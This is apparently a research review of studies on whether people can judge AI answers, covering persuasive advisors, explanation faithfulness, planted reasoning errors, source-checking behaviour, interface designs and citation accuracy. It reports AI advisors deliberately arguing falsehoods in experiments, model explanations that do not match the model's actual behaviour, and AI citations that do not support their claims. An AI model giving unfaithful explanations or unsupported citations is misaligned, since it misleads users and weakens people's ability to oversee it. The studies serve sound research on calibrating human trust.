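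Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI advisor. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched answers.

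| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation | Switched, if the advisor had always been right | Switched, if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were confidently right about (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were confidently right about (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

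Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly change how much people relied on the advisor. Even with feedback, when participants in Experiment 1 were unsure of the answer, most followed an advisor that had been wrong every time.

Learning from feedback also had a drawback. In Experiment 3, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer in the last conversation, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. People whose advisor had been right in every earlier conversation switched about three times as often as people whose advisor had always been wrong. Their trust matched the advisor's record, but they couldn't tell from a good record which answer would be the exception.

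People's ratings reflected the advisors' accuracy somewhat better than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, participants correctly reported that the advisor who was always right had made fewer errors than the one who was always wrong, yet they followed both equally often. An experimenter who collected only ratings could have concluded that people's trust matched the advisors' accuracy.

The conversations helped people recognise the truth when they had firm views of their own. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, among participants who got no feedback and disagreed with the advisor, 81% switched when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Other participants received only a one-line hint naming an answer, and they switched in 25% of cases when the hint was right and 32% when it was wrong. The arguments thus gave people something to judge, but also persuaded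 more of them to accept a wrong answer. This comparison is exploratory, and the advisors who argued for right answers also had better records.

Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones for people who were 90% confident in their own answer. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Most people consult an AI about things they don't know, so false claims would usually persuade them almost as much as true ones.

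Participants in Experiment 4 were better at telling when a human advisor was arguing for a falsehood than when an AI advisor was. On the last question, human advisors persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. An AI advisor persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

These experiments tested advisors that tried to persuade, and participants earned nothing for being right. An assistant that makes honest mistakes might be less convincing, and people might be more careful about a decision that affects them. The five conversations also took place in one session, whereas people use chatbots for months.

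When participants in a study by Jones and colleagues got no feedback, they often resisted an advisor's false claims in early conversations, but later relied on the advisor as much as people who had heard only true claims. The researchers suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. A source that contradicts an answer could provide the missing feedback, though Jones and colleagues did not test this.

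## Do readers understand the answer better, or only feel that they do?

An explanation that doesn't help people catch errors might still teach them something, but whether it appears to depends on how researchers measure understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident that they could predict its answers, but only about two percentage points more accurate. The clearest evidence of gains in understanding comes from experiments in which people used an AI to study a subject.

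### Three kinds of understanding

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader could come away understanding the subject, the argument for the answer, or the model, and each kind of understanding needs a different test.

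| What the reader understands | In this example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | What people in Morocco eat, and why | Ask new questions without the AI's help |
| Why the answer is right | That the answer follows because bacon is pork | Plant an error in the argument and see if the reader finds it |
| How the model reached the answer | Whether GPT-4 applies a rule about pork in Muslim countries | Ask the reader to predict its answer to a changed question |

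Researchers often survey people about the model. Malaviya and colleagues asked whether a rationale helped people understand the model's reasoning process, and Palod and colleagues asked whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Readers can't observe that process, so they can report only whether the text makes sense to them. Other survey questions are about the argument, such as whether people could follow each step without confusion, but people can follow every step of an argument that contains a mistake.

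How well people feel they understand an answer matters partly because it may affect their trust in it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts of what had influenced an AI system's decisions. Explanations written by a language model raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. The researchers' analysis suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood more. If they did not actually understand more, the added trust was unwarranted.

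### Predicting the model's next answer

Chen and colleagues tested counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation lets people work out how the model would answer changed versions of the question. If GPT-4 used the rule in its explanation, it should also answer that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

The table works through a small version of the test. Only the pork belly answer is GPT-4's own, and the others are hypothetical.

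| Changed question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find ham in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to find pork sausages in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to find a taxi in Casablanca? | None | Not counted |

The explanation's precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions to which the explanation implies an answer:

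precision = matching predictions / questions with an implied answer = 2/3, or about 67%

For yes-or-no questions like these, Chen and colleagues measured 81% precision when GPT-4 reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. To check that the measure worked, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

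People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Raters agreed moderately with one another (r = 0.39), but plausibility was almost unrelated to precision (r = 0.01). Choosing the explanations people found most plausible would therefore not have helped them predict the answers of these models, which are now old.

People might predict just as well from the model's first answer, so precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped. Hong and Roth therefore had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

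Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. They could also mislead people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a plausible detail that did not determine the model's next answer. People did worst when the changed question reversed an assumption, for example by replacing the king of France with a president. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

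Language models seem to benefit more from explanations than people do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's answers 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they had its explanations. Hong and Roth also tested AI readers, whose average gains were 15 to 32 points. These readers could decline to predict an answer, which probably lowered their scores when they had no explanations. The results still suggest that explanations contain information about a model's behaviour that human readers don't fully use.

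People can read a model's full reasoning trace and still misjudge which sentences influenced what it wrote later. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded whether the model then wrote something different at a later point. For each of 50 such points, 80 people with university degrees tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had made the difference when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, it was the right one only about 40% of the time.

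One trace concerned a man who runs 60-meter sprints. Deleting the sentence that restated the problem had no effect on the model's later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", probably because the number was still in the original question. Most readers would expect the later sentence to depend on the earlier one. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what came next. A low score on this test means that people could not tell which parts of the text had influenced the model, not that they misunderstood the arithmetic.

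### Finding a planted error

Park and colleagues tested whether people follow the argument itself by planting errors in it. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and a second model and two people checked it for errors. The researchers then left some of it unchanged. In the rest, they removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

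Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
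| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and fabrications about two-thirds of the time, but overlooked most missing steps. These are harder to notice because readers have to work out that something is absent. Some participants may also have filled in a gap without thinking of it as an error. The researchers asked directly about errors, so people would probably notice fewer in ordinary use.

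Trust correlated strongly with agreement (r = 0.82). People who reported an error tended to trust the system less (r = −0.45) and agree with it less (r = −0.29). Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. But participants who found a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without planted errors.

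These correlations don't show which came first. People who agree with a verdict may read the argument less carefully, or people who find an error may become less willing to agree. People can also reasonably agree with a moral verdict while rejecting the argument for it. Trusting the system with similar judgments after it has argued badly is harder to defend.

The researchers also varied the tone with words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust hardly differed, at 2.56 for the hedged tone and 2.70 for the other two. The percentages appear to include reasoning without planted errors, so fewer false alarms may explain part of the drop. The effect of tone was strongest for missing steps, which were already the hardest errors to find.

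### People can find an explanation clear even if no model used it

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people to rate reasoning about questions such as where else a man worked while employed at a certain university. They showed 25 people each one of four kinds of text: R1's full traces, summaries of them, post-hoc explanations of them, or short traces that a program assembled by fixed rules. The short traces named the type of question and the relevant fact.

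Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much the reasoning helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The rule-based traces, which a program produced by following a template, scored highest at 4.86, followed by the summaries at 4.53, the post-hoc explanations at 4.29 and R1's traces at 3.31.

Bhambri and colleagues then trained smaller models on each kind of text. R1's traces led to the most accurate answers in all but one of these models, and the rule-based traces led to the least accurate. So text that improves a model's answers can be harder for people to follow, and developers may need to write a separate explanation for users.

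The researchers tried to measure faithfulness by asking whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it matched the facts provided. These questions measure only whether the reasoning seemed complete and consistent with those facts.

In their study of news headlines, Sharma and colleagues told the model to give a false reason, in some responses, for the headline it had suggested. Participants trusted these responses about as much as the others when rating them one at a time, but ranked them lower when comparing them side by side.

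Sharma and colleagues infer that people can identify misleading explanations by comparing them with others but are poor at spotting them in isolation. However, most ratings were close to 4 out of 5, which left little room for differences. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had checked whether the supposedly genuine explanations were faithful. Participants may have ranked the false explanations lower only because those explanations fitted the headlines badly. A false explanation that fitted well might have ranked as high as a genuine one.

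### Why explanations feel clearer than they are

People also overestimate how well they understand things unrelated to AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Participants gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for how things work than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

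Someone who reads an AI's explanation usually doesn't produce their own, which is the step that exposed the illusion. Access to an answer may also strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that users of an AI system felt they understood it after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

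Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes how Weisberg and colleagues showed people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that only restated the finding. Some versions added information about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that these additions raised people's ratings, especially for bad explanations, although experts thought they made good explanations worse. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually chose the good one unless only the bad one mentioned the brain.

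*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people were also more satisfied with longer explanations. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer AI explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An AI can easily add technical terms and extra steps, so people may be more satisfied because of details that explain nothing. But the psychology experiments measured how people judged explanations and were not designed to show how much people learn from AI.

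### When people do learn

Experiments that test people on new questions give more encouraging results, though not always. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. The tutors knew which questions a student had got wrong on a first test but could not see the final test. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, with the researchers defining "equivalent" as within a quarter of a standard deviation.

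In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI improved their test scores by about one standard deviation in a single session. Students with access to AI gained roughly a quarter more, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. They were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so their immediate advantage may be partly inflated. Students with AI learned more but did not rate their own knowledge any higher, the reverse of what Hong and Roth found.

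AI help can also leave people less able to work alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested this with fractions and reading comprehension. In the reading experiment, 104 people could use GPT-5 for five problems and then had to solve three without it, while 97 others worked alone throughout. The researchers concluded that AI assistance made people perform worse and give up sooner when they later worked without it. These results may differ from those with the GRE tutors partly because people here used the AI to finish problems, whereas the tutors planned lessons and set practice questions.

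All three experiments tested more than the effect of reading an AI's reasoning. Tutoring includes practice and feedback, and a student with a chatbot can ask for examples or further explanation. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, researchers could give all participants the same correct answer, show the reasoning to only some of them, and then have everyone answer related questions without the AI.

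## Do readers check sources, and does better presentation help?

People rarely open the sources an AI answer cites. Putting the relevant evidence next to a claim has helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Moving the links, adding warnings or labelling an answer as reliable has mostly changed how people rate the answer, how readily they accept it or how long they spend on it.

### What people do with sources in ordinary use

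Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

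The differences remained significant after the researchers accounted for the type of query and each person's habits. But Google chooses which searches get an Overview, and it shows them more often for questions, which a short summary can often answer. The data therefore don't establish that Overviews made people click less.

The 1% figure is probably too low. The researchers counted only clicks on the first three sources, and they collected the search pages again in April, when some Overviews may have cited different pages. Some phones hid the sources until the user tapped "Show more". Clicks would still be rare even if the true figure were several times higher. Browsing data can't show whether people read the Overview, believed it or already knew the answer.

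In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and to judge whether the answers were accurate. This task should have encouraged them to check sources, yet even the highest rates, both for ChatGPT, were only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

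The researchers see a possible "trust gap", in which people accept answers without checking them. However, satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and a student could have read a website's name without pointing the mouse at it. The rates are similar to those in experiments by Ding and colleagues, whose participants checked citations in about a tenth of answers, and by Kim and colleagues, whose participants opened a link in about a quarter of cases. All three are well above 1%, perhaps because people check more when a researcher has asked them to rate or judge answers.

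Some people question the chatbot instead of opening a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in two collections of real conversations. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to answers that contained something to check. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers they replied to.

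This kind of scrutiny is not the same as verification, because someone who types "Are you sure?" is asking the system to confirm its own claim. The analysis also leaves out answers that received no reply, and it counts people who looked an answer up elsewhere and then carried on as having accepted it.

Readers often had few links to click. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address, while 31.9% contained phrases that invoked research, reports or experts. A small audit suggests that about a third of those phrases were false matches, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The saved conversations had also lost some links, since even the AI search engine Perplexity had web addresses in only 0.5% of its saved answers.

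Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to question an answer if it contained a link. Links may give people something to dispute, or people who already have doubts may ask for links. Biswas and Lin can't tell which explanation is right because the links weren't randomly assigned.

People say they are more careful than the click data suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included searching online and reviewing the AI's own sources. These reports can be consistent with the click data, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check.

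### When is checking worth the effort?

Readers who don't click on a source may not need to, because the answer matches what they already know or because little depends on it. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would skip the sources when in a rush "because then I would have to do extra work".

A simple calculation shows when that is sensible. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, H the time a mistake would cost, and V the time the check takes. Checking saves time on average if

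p × d × H > V

Suppose that one answer in 20 is wrong, that a check catches 60% of errors and that a mistake wastes an hour. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes, so it is worth spending ten seconds checking a quotation but not ten minutes checking a web page. If a mistake did as much harm as 100 lost hours, a check would save three hours on average, and either check would be worthwhile.

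Readers could also ignore the evidence and work out the answer themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI reports that a maze has a way through. With only that answer, the reader must solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the path, the reader can check whether it crosses a wall.

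They compare this to NP-complete problems in mathematics, which seem to take very long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, as long as people can check it.

The value of evidence therefore depends on what the reader has to do with it:

- **A quoted sentence.** If an answer dates a film to 2002 and the quotation beside it gives 2003, the reader can see the mismatch in seconds. Finding the date independently might take a minute or two. The quotation makes checking cheaper, provided that it is genuine and comes from a reliable source.
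- **A long web page.** At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word page takes 20 minutes to read. If a new search would settle the question in two minutes, a sensible reader will ignore the link. A link that opens the page at the right sentence makes the check almost as cheap as reading a quotation.
- **A long proof.** A mathematician might need months to find a proof but only days to check it, so the proof saves a great deal of work. A reader without the training can do neither, and may simply be impressed by it. If the proof is in a formal language, software can check the steps, and the reader only has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

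Failed checks are less conclusive than successful ones. If an AI claims that a maze has an exit but its path runs into a wall, its argument is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a quotation that doesn't support a claim gives the reader a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from published studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the AI also did better without explanations. This pattern fits the argument, but five cases are few, and the researchers classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. Most of the other 24 explanations showed which features had influenced the AI,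 so they are weak evidence about modern written rationales.

### Passages took longer to read than explanations but misled people less

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compared Wikipedia paragraphs with ChatGPT's explanations as aids to fact-checking. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive. One group saw no evidence. Other groups saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation that ChatGPT had based on those paragraphs, or both. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

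People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was faster, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages, but it doesn't seem clearly better once the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw | Judged correctly when ChatGPT was right | Judged correctly when ChatGPT was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
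|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The d′ values, calculated for this report, treat each judgment as agreeing or disagreeing with ChatGPT's verdict, even for people who never saw it. Passages and explanations both raised sensitivity, but the differences between them are too small to interpret with 16 people per group. A clearer difference is that when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanation did worse than people with no help.

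Compared with passages, explanations raised the share of correct judgments by eight percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong. Explanations therefore produce more correct judgments overall if the model is right more than 19 / (8 + 19), or about 70%, of the time. ChatGPT was right only slightly more often than that, so the two formats led to almost the same overall accuracy.

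People who saw both the passages and the explanation took the longest, at 2.7 minutes, and were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the passages. Neither were people who saw two-sided explanations. But the passages did change how people caught ChatGPT's mistakes. People who saw only the explanation most often caught them by noticing that it contradicted itself. Those who also had the passages relied on them in 63.5% of the cases where they overruled a wrong explanation.

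The passages could have been easier to use. Ten paragraphs came to about 1,900 words, more than most people can read in two and a half minutes, so participants must have skimmed, with some help from highlighted keywords. The passages also lacked some of the necessary evidence for almost a fifth of the claims. A few well-chosen sentences might have helped participants catch more errors in less time, though the researchers didn't test this.

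### Does it matter where the sources appear?

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care, with help from an AI search assistant. They randomly varied where the source details appeared: in a list that people had to expand, in a card that popped up when they pointed at a citation, at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text.

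| Sources appeared in | Times people pointed at a source card | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 5 | 69 |
| Pop-up card | 6 | 23 |
| Foot of the answer | 26 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 33 | 52 |

The designs ranked differently on the two measures of engagement. People pointed at cards most often in the sidebar, but some of this may have been the mouse passing over cards that were always on screen. They spent the most time reading sources with the expandable list, which made sources least visible. Pop-up cards may have led to little reading because people learned enough from the preview.

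Placement had no significant effect on trust or on how transparent people found the system. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can make people work harder without losing their trust. That conclusion is too strong, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that trust was equal. They also report no results for a group without sources, so the experiment can't show whether sources raised trust.

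The sidebar may have helped people use many sources at once. A language model graded the essays for critical thinking. When the assistant's answers had few citations, sidebar users scored lower than users of the expandable list, but they did better relative to list users as the number of citations increased. The published coefficients are heavily rounded, but they suggest that sidebar users scored higher above roughly 18 citations. The average participant saw about 26.

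However, the number of citations was not random, since people who asked more questions received more. Unlike most chatbot users, participants also had a reason to look at sources, because they had to cite at least four. The researchers didn't plant errors in the answers, so a better essay score doesn't mean that people were better at noticing false claims.

### Pointing out mismatches between a claim and its evidence

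A design can also show readers what to compare. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate ten claims about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, another also saw the program code and its output, and a third saw a panel with the steps and results of the analysis.

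In the first experiment, with 90 people, every claim was correct. Average ratings were 0.93 without support, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the panel. Like Malaviya and colleagues' comparison of five explanation formats on correct answers, this experiment couldn't show whether the support helped people recognise errors. Law and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 90 new people and made four of the ten claims wrong. The panel version marked each wrong claim and the mismatch in red.

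| What people saw | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Difference | Reliability of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 | 1.37 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 | 1.80 |
| Panel with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 | 0.77 |

The panel produced by far the largest difference, but it marked the errors in red, so participants hardly had to find them themselves. For example, it marked a claim that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the ratio in the data was 1,844. Because the researchers had planted the errors, the red marks were always right. The experiment therefore shows that people believe a checker that makes no mistakes. A real checker would miss some errors, and readers might assume that the claims it left unmarked had been verified.

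The results for code are better evidence about unaided checking, because nothing marked the errors. People still rated wrong claims 2.37 points lower than correct ones, although 16 of the 30 in this group were beginners at coding or had no experience. They may have compared the claims with the printed output instead of following the code. They gave the chatbot the highest average reliability rating, even though four of its ten claims were wrong.

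PaperTrail, a tool for researchers, breaks an answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from scientific papers. It also lists relevant claims that the papers make but the answer omits. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the tool with 26 NASA researchers and engineers. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that linked sentences in the AI assistant's answers to passages in the papers.

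Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, averaging 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22 without it (p = 0.015). But they changed the drafts about equally. Reliance, measured by how similar the edited text was to the original (1 means no changes), averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, not a significant difference. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly less usable.

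Lack of time may explain why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the software was slow, and over half the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

The measure of reliance is also crude, because correcting a false number might change one word, while rewriting a sound paragraph for style could change fifty. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people correct errors.

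It is also unclear whether the lower trust was warranted. PaperTrail showed omitted claims on red cards, and any short answer about four long papers must omit most of what they contain. Some participants may have taken the red cards as a sign of a poor answer even when the omissions were reasonable.

### Labels and warnings

A label takes almost no effort to read, but it gives people no evidence, so they have to trust the label itself. Warren and colleagues tested several labels with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with icons representing sources, an indication of high or low confidence, both, or neither.

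People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The type of label had a very small overall effect on these ratings, and no two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

The level of confidence shown on the label mattered more. People who saw a high-confidence label rated accuracy at 3.77, and those who saw a low-confidence label rated it at 3.62. The researchers had paired both levels of confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the labels carried no information about accuracy, but they still shifted ratings by about as much as the answers' actual correctness did. Labels like these would help people only if a system's stated confidence closely tracked its accuracy.

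Interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, which would make her own check seem unnecessary.

The source icons had little effect, but participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a significant effect on trust.

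Warnings can make people more careful without making them more discerning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admissions test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. They could earn a bonus for accuracy both times. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three alternatives:

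- a disclaimer about relying on the model
- highlighting of words about which the model was uncertain
- advice that guided people towards an answer without stating it

The changes could reduce overreliance, but generally by making people follow less advice overall, including good advice. Leaving the answer unstated helped people stick to their own judgment when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

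The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jar questions. One possible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so people who are reminded to be careful can work through it themselves. A photograph of a jar hides many of the beans, so people can't count them all however careful they are. But there were only two questions of each type, so the difference could also be due to the particular questions.

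### Which designs improved discrimination?

The best evidence is for showing people source text that they can compare with a claim. Retrieved passages made people more accurate at fact-checking, and did not sharply reduce their accuracy when the model was wrong, as explanations did. Seeing code and its output also helped people tell correct claims about data from incorrect ones, although that experiment measured ratings, not decisions. Marking mismatches in red had the largest effect, but only with a checker that was always right.

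The other designs lack such evidence. Sidebars and pop-up cards changed how people moved through sources and possibly how well they wrote, but nobody tested whether they exposed errors. PaperTrail lowered trust and usability ratings but did not measurably change how people edited. Confidence labels moved ratings up or down regardless of accuracy, and most of the interventions that Bo and colleagues tested reduced one kind of mistake but increased another.

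In most of these experiments, participants saw the evidence on the screen and had to judge or edit what the AI had written. In ordinary use, people have to decide whether to look at the evidence, and the browsing data suggest that they seldom do. A product team could test whether the benefit persists in ordinary use by automatically showing a random half of users the relevant sentence from each source, then measuring how often each half acts on answers later found to be wrong.

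## How often do citations and displayed reasoning deserve belief?

Showing readers evidence helps them only if it is sound. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the sources that helped people reject wrong answers were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people who use AI tools can't count on that. In a 2026 audit of AI research tools, nearly all the links from leading models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Displayed reasoning has a similar weakness, because models often leave out something that changed their answer.

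### Four ways a citation can fail

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google thousands of health questions for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that instruction. The table shows this failure in its second row, along with three others that could have affected the same advice.

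| Failure | What it would look like here | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A link to a leaflet that nobody wrote | Try to open it |
| The source does not support the claim | A real page on head injuries that never mentions keeping a child awake | Read the page |
| The source is unreliable | An anonymous forum post with the same advice | Compare it with better sources |
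| The model did not use the source | A page with the same advice, which the system found after writing the answer | Nothing on the page would reveal it |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, argues that ordinary citations often show only that a source exists, and sometimes don't show even that. It cites SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of medical answers, which found that an answer with valid links could still lack full support from its sources, even when the model had retrieved pages before writing.

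### Citation recall and precision

Most audits build on two measures from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they belong to. Citations that each support part of a statement count towards precision only if together they support all of it.

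Suppose that an AI system writes five sentences about cycling and cites pages A to F.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling strengthens the heart and lowers cholesterol. | A covers the heart, B covers cholesterol | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It burns about 500 calories an hour. | C gives the figure, D is about bicycle repair | Yes | 1 of 2 |
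| It is easier on the knees than running. | E says cycling is gentle on the knees but doesn't mention running | No | 0 of 1 |
| Adults should exercise for at least 150 minutes a week. | No citation | No | None given |
| Many people with arthritis can cycle. | F says so | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Dropping the citations to D and E would raise precision to 100% without giving readers any more support. Neither score measures whether the answer is true. The uncited sentence lowers recall even if it is right, and both scores would stay the same if page C gave the wrong figure.

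In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to four AI search engines, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (r = −0.96). The researchers suggest that engines which copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but included text that was less relevant. A correlation this strong probably compares the averages of only four engines, so it is weak evidence about individual answers.

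### Sources in answers about the news

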